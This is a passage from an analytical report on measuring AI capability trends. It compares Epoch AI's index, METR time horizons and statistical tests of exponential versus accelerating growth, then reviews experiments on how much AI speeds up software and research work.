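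| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The best score rose by 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by 17 in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra.

### What a point means

Readers can interpret a score such as 150 by looking at how models with different scores did on particular tests. The figures below come from an earlier edition of the index, in which Epoch AI rated each setting of a model separately. The last column covers the three easier tiers of FrontierMath.

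| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Scores on the competition exam rose enormously over the ten index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, but only slightly over the next ten, because o3-mini had already solved most of the problems.

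Epoch AI says that a gain of ten points should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but users' impressions don't always match this. Ho and colleagues put the step from an early version of GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 of their units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many models released in between made the change less noticeable, and they warn that data from before 2023 are sparse. Another possible explanation is that equal steps on the index aren't equal improvements in what users care about.

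Within three families of Llama models, each built with one set of methods, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ten times as much compute added about nine points on average, with a range of seven to 11 across the families. Scores can also rise without extra compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added about 0.3 units, or seven points, a year at the frontier, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units.

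### A straight line in ECI is exponential growth in task length

The ECI can also be compared with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from single benchmarks. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, since any two measures that rise over the same years will be correlated.

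When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. This rule of thumb implies that the horizon grew about 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while METR's estimates imply growth of about 50-fold.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the ECI has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. By the rule of thumb, that equals 2.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every 4.3 months. Linear growth in the index is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and an upward bend would mean that task length was growing faster than exponentially.

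Asking whether the ECI itself grows exponentially makes no sense, because its zero is arbitrary. A gain of 14 points from GPT-5's level is a 9% increase. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, the same gain would be 28%. A change in slope is more meaningful because it doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, but it does depend on whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The table shows the same invented progress on four scales.

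| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 | Straight line |
| Time horizon in minutes, doubling every five points | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | Bends upward |
| Square of (ECI − 120), divided by 10 | 10 | 22.5 | 40 | 62.5 | 90 | Bends upward |
| Square root of (ECI − 120), times 10 | 31.6 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 50 | 54.8 | Flattens |

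All four scales rank the models identically. The ECI spaces them as it does because its formula assumes a logistic curve for every benchmark. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Models* calls the freedom to choose another curve "link freedom" and lists it as a caveat of such measurement. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. The two versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data do not show which curve is right.

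Even with the logistic curve, the data only loosely determine the spacing of the scale, because each benchmark covers a limited part of it and has its own fitted slope. Stretching the upper end of the scale a little and slightly lowering the slopes of the hard benchmarks would leave almost every predicted score unchanged. A gradual bend in the index over several years is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself. A sudden change in the index's growth rate is harder to attribute to stretching, because the scale would have to stretch abruptly at one level of capability, and benchmarks that span that level should then fit the formula badly.

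The meaning of "exponential" also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. An "exponential" curve there means that the logarithm grows exponentially, so the time horizon in hours grows much faster than exponentially.

### The choice of benchmarks

To see how much their results depended on particular tests, Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping some of the benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for all the benchmarks, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. No small group of tests is responsible for the upward trend. But dropping tests at random can't reveal a bias that most of them share, and Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Todd's best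 guess is that mathematics drives Epoch AI's index at the top, while Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and other work by AI agents. He prefers Anthropic's version for detecting a self-improvement loop, because he thinks agentic coding matters more for starting one.

The weighting is partly accidental, because splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make it count about twice as much in the index. The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%, but guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key lower the maximum.

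### Precision at the frontier

Like METR's suite, the ECI needs tests that the best models sometimes fail. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most of their scores are on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes those benchmarks look harder than they are. If so, a model that does well on them may be rated too highly until more results come in.

The intervals in Epoch AI's data are wide at the top of the scale. Claude Fable 5's interval covers 6.4 points, or more than five months of progress at the recent rate, compared with 2.8 points for o1. This is partly because Fable 5, unlike o1, falls outside the range between the two models with fixed scores. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are within a point of one another, so their order means little.

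### Changes between editions

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a new benchmark or model can change the ratings of old ones. Between two editions, GPT-4 moved from 125.7 to 126.2, but Llama 2-70B fell from 116.8 to 113.6 and OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.3 to 147.1. Part of the difference probably comes from a change of method. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI used to rate each setting of a model separately and now uses the model's best result across all settings.

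These revisions are large enough to create a false acceleration. In the later edition, the frontier rose by 8.0 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Using o3's value from the earlier edition would make the rise 10.8 points, and progress would seem a third faster. A trend is only reliable if all its values come from the same edition.

### Tuning to the tests

Companies can make their models look better by tuning them on material close to the tests or by publishing only flattering results. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike, but this doesn't prevent tuning. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively than others, so the index may make those models look closer to the frontier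 than they are.

Ho and colleagues looked for tuning by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. On average, models rated 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about three ECI points or two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large 22% of the time on average, so the difference could easily be chance. But 19 benchmarks may be too few to detect a real effect of this size, and a company may tune a model for a test without publishing the result.

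### One number for many abilities

A single capability score predicts results on most benchmarks fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions differ by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

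If AI improves quickly in some fields and slowly in others, how fast the index rises depends on how many of its tests come from each. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* warns that the recent gains may not extend beyond mathematics and programming, where companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it scales each one to match the general index. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The separate indices can therefore show that one model is unusually strong in mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is further ahead in mathematics than in software.

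## Statistical tests of whether progress is exponential or faster

Suppose one quantity grows steadily, doubling every seven months. An accelerating quantity also takes seven months to double at first, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (6.3 months, then 5.7, and so on). The table shows how many times its starting size each quantity has reached.

| Months | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
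|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.3 | 10.8 | 35 | 116 | 380 |
| Accelerating | 3.4 | 15.8 | 116 | 2,030 | 363,000 |
| Accelerating divided by steady | 1.05 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 17 | 950 |

The accelerating quantity would reach infinity after 70 months, but it is hard to distinguish from the steady one for the first two years. After 24 months, the two differ by a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in measured time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of four. After 48 months, the two quantities differ by a factor of 17, which would be detectable even with that much uncertainty.

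A direct test would compare growth in the first and second halves of the period. The accelerating quantity doubles 1.8 times in its first year and 2.2 times in its second, a difference of 0.4 doublings. If a researcher measured three models a year apart, each with an interval as wide as GPT-5's and with independent errors, the standard error on that difference would be about 1.3 doublings. Over four years, with measurements two years apart, the difference would be 3.0 doublings, more than twice the standard error. Real tests are somewhat more precise because METR has more than three models, and the models tend to fail the same tasks, so their errors partly cancel when they are compared.

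Real tests do worse in another respect, because nobody knows the starting rate. A quantity that doubles every six months nearly matches the accelerating one after 24 months, and the two never differ by more than about 16% before then.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

With so much noise, a curve can fit past results closely and still forecast badly, especially if it has many parameters. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

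The table lists the eight curves, roughly from slowest to fastest growth. The right-hand column shows what each one means for METR's horizons, measured in hours.

| Curve fitted to the score | Growth of task length |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
| A straight line with at most one bend, at a date chosen from the data | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
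| A line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time | Slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | Growth rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law with an exponent above 1 | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, such as METR's horizons up to January 2024, and measured how far the curve's predictions missed the later results. It then added one more result to the fitting data and repeated the test. The main score, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the typical error over the next six months. Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran the test on daily values interpolated between record-setting models. Its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

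Progress on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit these three measures best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. For METR's time horizons, this means two periods of exponential growth, with no continuing acceleration within either.

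The pair of lines has only a small advantage. When Epoch AI checked each ranking by leaving out single results or short stretches of data, several curves with a steadily rising slope came close to the best on all three measures. Six months is also a short time over which to compare forecasts. In the calculation above, a steady trend drawn through the first 24 months would be only about 20% too low at month 30. Epoch AI also chose to include the pair of lines with hindsight, already knowing that reasoning models had done unusually well.

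WeirdML V2 was the exception, with no sign of acceleration: a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. But the series includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

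On the ECI, the faster pace that began in April 2024 has held steady, at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025 and about 14 in data up to September 2026. If progress had kept accelerating, the newer models should have raised the rate. The two figures come from different editions of the index and use different starting dates, but they fit a single speed-up better than continued acceleration.

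### METR's doubling times by starting year

METR's doubling times get shorter when the calculation starts from a later date. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The first figure for suite 1.1 uses the original suite's horizons for the oldest models.

| Models released since | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
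| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

A single change of pace can produce the same pattern in each column as a continuing acceleration. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months for five years and then every four months for two years. The average doubling time would be 6.2 months over all seven years, 4.8 months over the last three and 4.0 months over the last two, falling because the later windows contain less of the slow period. Showing that the rate was still rising would require doubling times that keep falling across windows that all begin after the change. Those windows contain few models, and METR gives no interval even for the one that starts in 2024.

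The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. Moving to suite 1.1 cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and errors in its estimates of how long the rest take could distort the recent trend. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for a group of tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

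The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, could also create false acceleration. In their preferred model, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better, at every task length, than one with a four-minute horizon. The flat stretch probably did not create the bend in METR's chart, because METR's published horizons follow the underlying ability scores almost exactly. However, the best AI models did cross that stretch during 2024, just as growth sped up. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May, and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December.

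New trends also take time to appear in the data. In March 2025, six months after the first reasoning model, Kwa and colleagues still found that growth since 2023 matched the rate since 2019 to within 11%. A later chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The figure since 2023 had barely changed from 131 days in January. This is weak evidence that growth had stopped accelerating, because METR's March correction lowered the horizons of recent models between the two estimates.

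### A one-time gain from reasoning models

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox attributes the speed-up to reasoning models and puts the doubling time at around seven months before them and 3.5 months after. If so, the faster pace came from one very productive new method that AI developers found, and is not evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

How long such a speed-up lasts depends on its source. If companies at first gave reinforcement learning only a small share of their computing power, they could increase the amount it used much faster than their total supply of chips. This faster expansion would have to end once reinforcement learning took up a large share, and the doubling time could then move back towards seven months. Time horizons would still be longer than without the speed-up, by a factor of about 11 if they had doubled every 3.5 months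 instead of every seven for two years.

The label "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of one another. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power used when models answer questions, and the written reasoning itself, but its test cannot separate their effects. Fox adds that the speed-up is less clear on METR's chart of 80% horizons. Fox also says that another breakthrough, for instance in models that keep learning after training, could speed up progress again.

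If written reasoning caused the speed-up, models that answer without it should have sped up less. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models answering without written reasoning. An exponential fit the leading models with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for a straight line. The small gap between the exponential and the hyperbola is weak evidence against the hyperbola. Stronger evidence is that the date at which the hyperbola became infinite varied widely across resamples of the data. The comparison is consistent with written reasoning having caused a one-time speed-up, but it does not test that explanation, because none of the three curves allowed for a change of pace in 2024.

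### Curves that agree about the past

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the results from METR's suite 1.1 to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together, rather than estimating horizons first and then fitting a trend to them. Four shapes of trend fitted the results about equally well. The table gives the average forecast, with 95% intervals, for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and when it will reach 125 years. Some forecasters have put the horizon of an AI that could take over coding completely as high as 125 years.

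| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

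The forecasts for a one-month horizon overlap heavily, but for a 125-year horizon their averages are more than two years apart. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the human task times as exact. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers it fairly unlikely that more complex models would move horizons outside the published intervals, but those intervals are wide enough to fit several trend shapes.

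Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The Bayesian fit started from an assumed range for that date and updated it using METR's results. The range hardly changed, so the results contained practically no information about when such a date might be, if there is one.

Kwa replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 and that several of the curves would probably fit those older models badly. Moss repeated the analysis with them included, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although no smooth curve quite fitted a kink in the data. Moss did not try a straight line with a break in it, which was the explanation that did best in Epoch AI's test.

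### Whether AGI requires an infinite horizon

Some forecasters argue that if AGI arrives at all, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* explains this reasoning, which underlies the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027. On this argument, an AGI could do any task that people can do, however long, with a reasonable chance of success. Its time horizon would therefore be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

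In his January note for METR, Kwa calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be. In the AI Futures model, one parameter sets how hard each doubling is compared with the last. Growth is exponential if the parameter is 1 and faster if it is below 1. Raising it from 0.92 to 1, with everything else at its default, moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. At 0.92, each doubling is only 8% easier than the last, which is far too small a change to detect in METR's data.

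The argument also doesn't establish when the curve would bend. Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before AGI and only then rise much faster, which would be too late for the bend to be useful as a warning. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive can accept every step of the argument and conclude that the curve will never bend.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* questions whether the horizon would be infinite. Tasks can take people a long time because they are hard or because they have many steps. A clever enough AI might overcome any difficulty, but if every step carries some risk of a mistake it cannot recover from, it will fail at a long enough task. If an AI has a 1% chance of such a mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. At 0.1% the horizon is 693 hours, and it becomes infinite only if the risk falls to zero. Each halving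 of the risk roughly doubles the horizon, so if the risk kept falling by the same percentage each year, the horizon would grow exponentially.

METR's longer tasks are harder and have more steps than its shorter ones, so the current trend combines the effects of difficulty and number of steps. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* predicts that growth will stay exponential if mistakes are the main obstacle, but will speed up at some point if difficulty is. Its analysis cannot determine which is the main obstacle now.

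Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, so it would not necessarily mean an explosion in intelligence.

AGI may not need an infinite horizon. Fox suggests that an AI with a one-year horizon, which exponential growth can reach, might manage any task in its field, because people can split even very complex problems into pieces that take a year each. But if each piece succeeds half the time, only about one in 1,000 ten-piece projects will succeed at the first attempt. Splitting the work helps only if a person or another AI can spot the failed pieces and repeat them.

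### Time horizons relative to human performance

The people METR hired also have a finite time horizon. A curve fitted to their recorded successes and failures puts their success rate at 50% for tasks of 98 minutes. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite was already longer than theirs.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate equals that of people. People's success rates fall more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer, so the AI is more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than this horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 4.5 hours by this measure. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

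It can also become infinite without the AI being perfect. If the success rate is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length t, the crossing point is at

log₂(t) = (a − a_h) / (b − b_h)

where a and a_h are the heights of the AI and human curves, and b and b_h are how steeply they fall. When the AI's curve becomes as shallow as the human one, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. A hyperbola is therefore a natural shape for the trend. The post compared it with an exponential using Akaike weights, which share out support between curves according to how well they fit and penalise extra parameters. The hyperbola got 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but only 0.45 for METR's 50% horizon. The author warns that these results depend heavily on which models are included, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

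The result for Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested after most of the analysis was finished, shows how unstable the measure is. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month, was 440 minutes. The billionfold difference comes from the steepness of the curves, which was 0.38 for people, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for Codex-Max. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a steepness of 0.45, its curve would have crossed the human curve at about 100,000 minutes.

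An AI can also get a shallower curve by doing worse on short tasks. A commenter on the post suspected this had happened, and the author confirmed that Opus 4.5 was slightly weaker than earlier models on these tasks. The commenter also pointed out that the steepness had not changed consistently from one model to the next. The author replied that the trend was noisy but statistically significant for OpenAI's models.

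The human data are no more reliable. METR plays down these success rates because the engineers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The fitted curve implies that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, though professionals routinely complete projects of that length. If people's success rate on 16-hour tasks were 50% instead of the fitted 22%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. The post makes a reasonable case for comparing AI with people at every task length, but its data are too weak for its hyperbola to be evidence that AI progress is hyperbolic.

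### The case for an S-curve

All these curves assume that growth continues. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a slowdown equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, after which growth in hours slows. METR had placed that point far in the future.

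Ge and colleagues' explanation starts from the same event as the one-time reading. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning. The base curve passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to do so in June 2026. They prove that several such curves, each starting after the last, can together look like exponential growth until the final one levels off. Progress would then continue only if researchers kept finding new methods as productive as reasoning.

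The single S-curve has since failed, because measured time horizons have passed its maximum. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its steepest point, which this one placed around June 2025. The best models then had horizons close to 100 minutes, so the maximum would be about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite in November 2025, though the confidence interval was very wide. Three months later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a lower bound of five hours.

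The two-part model is harder to rule out. Its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run trend until July 2026 and levelled off after that. Opus 4.6 was well above both the forecast and the trend, as a seven-month doubling from Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have given about four hours in February. This result counts against the estimated ceiling, but a similar curve with a higher ceiling would fit it. Before the predicted slowdown was due, METR's suite had also become unreliable for measurements above 16 hours.

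The evidence for the S-curves was weak from the beginning. Ge and colleagues compared curves by their squared errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4 as for Codex-Max, though it would triple GPT-4's estimate and is only 6% of Codex-Max's. They also measured fit on the same data they had used to draw the curves. They acknowledge both limitations. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

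### Measuring jolts

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes looking for acceleration without first choosing a curve. If C(t) measures capability, its first derivative is the speed of progress, its second is the acceleration, and its third shows whether the acceleration is increasing. Orban calls a positive third derivative a jolt and defines super-exponential growth as growth with a jolt.

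That definition includes ordinary exponential growth. If C = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever C is growing. A quantity that steadily doubles every seven months would therefore pass a test for jolts. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, because it must also be large enough relative to the lower derivatives.

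A ratio that Orban defines for comparing different technologies would be more useful:

J = (C‴ · C) / (C′ · C″)

J is exactly 1 for an exponential with any growth rate, and 3 for the hyperbola C = 1/(T − t). Values reliably above 1 would therefore suggest growth faster than exponential, provided that the scale of C is meaningful.

Noise is the main obstacle. Orban tested a detector only on simulated data. It found 95% of jolts with a 5% false alarm rate when noise was low, and 85% with a 15% false alarm rate when noise was high. Estimating a third derivative takes at least four measurements and magnifies their errors. If four evenly spaced results have independent errors of equal size, the error on their third difference is about 4.5 times as large. Looking for a change in the slope of the horizon's logarithm, as Epoch AI and METR do, is simpler because it needs only three measurements and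 magnifies the error about 2.4 times.

### Data that would separate the hypotheses

The explanations predict different results for models released since late 2024 and for work that computers cannot easily check, where reinforcement learning is harder to use.

| Explanation | Doubling time among reasoning models | Work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain from reasoning | Constant, possibly returning towards seven months | Little speed-up |
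| AI increasingly speeds up AI research | Keeps getting shorter | Probably speeds up as well |
| S-curve | Gets longer unless researchers find a new method | No clear prediction |

The doubling time among reasoning models is the more direct test, but measuring it requires longer tasks. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 1,024 hours after two years, or about half a working year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it reaches about 6,600 hours, or more than three working years. That difference is larger than the interval for GPT-5. But the longest tasks in METR's suite 1.1 take about 30 hours, and reliably measuring even a 1,000-hour horizon would require tasks that take people months.

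Better measurements of how long people take on the tasks would help sooner. Moss would need individual completion times for each task, instead of averages, to work out how uncertain the horizons are. Timing people on the long tasks in suite 1.1 would show whether the estimated times exaggerated the recent speed-up. METR would also have to run old and new models on the same tasks, because replacing tasks has already changed the trend by as much as some of the disputed effects.

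Tests on other kinds of work could help to identify the cause. A long series of results on work that needs judgement, with models from before and after 2024, would be more informative than WeirdML V2. Results for unreleased models, which METR examined in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, would show more accurately when improvements happened.

Supporters of each explanation could also publish a forecast, with its range of error, in advance for every new model. The forecasts could then be scored as results came in, and nobody could choose a curve after seeing the data. For example, Ge and colleagues published a single S-curve with a dated prediction, and results from the next few models showed that the curve was wrong.

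## Experiments on how much AI speeds up research and engineering

Trend lines can show that AI progress sped up, but not whether AI's help with research caused the speedup. Experiments can measure that help directly by comparing people's work with and without AI, or AI's unaided work with people's, on the same kind of task.

### METR's trials with software developers

Most early trials found that AI made programmers faster, but the trials had weaknesses. In one, participants wrote a simple web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data. Others counted lines of code or code changes in real projects and found gains of 14–51%, but AI can raise those counts just by writing longer code.

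Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers defined the tasks before the toss, so access to AI could not affect how they defined them.

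The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect on speed, because it was measured with models from early 2025 and developers who knew their projects unusually well. The developers' mistake about their own speed will matter for longer, because it is a reason to distrust the staff surveys that AI companies publish.

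METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The table includes its results, which *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes as unreliable. The last column converts time into speed, so 2 would mean working twice as fast.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed relative to no AI |
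|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, developers' forecast | −24% | – | 1.32 |
| First trial, developers' later estimate | −20% | – | 1.25 |
| First trial, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

By the time of the second trial, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

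A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 80% on three, the average saving is 27.5%. If the developer holds back those three, the trial measures only 5%. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made the hours they recorded for a task hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much more.

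One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, was a pilot of this approach. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months apart. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain for four months, but it comes from one task with a clear numerical goal, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

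### Making training code faster

AI can also attempt such tasks alone. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

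Comparing the models is informative because they all started from the same code. But Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room that code leaves for improvement, and that 52 times is not a real-world training speed-up. The human figure also covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a researcher could get in a month.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much speedups depend on the starting code. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. At first they mostly borrowed known techniques, and each 1% gain cost around $200 of their time. Later gains came from new ideas, and each 1% cost more than ten times as much. AI can make enormous gains on unoptimised code with known techniques, so those gains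 are weak evidence of how much it could improve code that experts have already spent years optimising.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) used the speedrun to test how much AI can improve code that is already heavily optimised. It introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

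1. **Estimate what an improvement costs when people make it.** Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six record-setting changes, which together cut training time by 9.8%. An AI model also estimated the hours behind every record, and METR scaled its estimates up because they were too low for those six. The result was about 16 hours per 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
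2. **Measure what the agent achieves as it spends money.** METR ran agents based on six models, starting from the record of March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days on the AI model itself and on chips for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated the measurements for every claimed improvement at least 40 times.
3. **Find where the two curves cross.** An agent that has gained 1% after spending $2,500 has done exactly as well as people would have, so its horizon is $2,500.

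The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the repeat measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final gain of about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of 4%.

The horizon depends heavily on the first step.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
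|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
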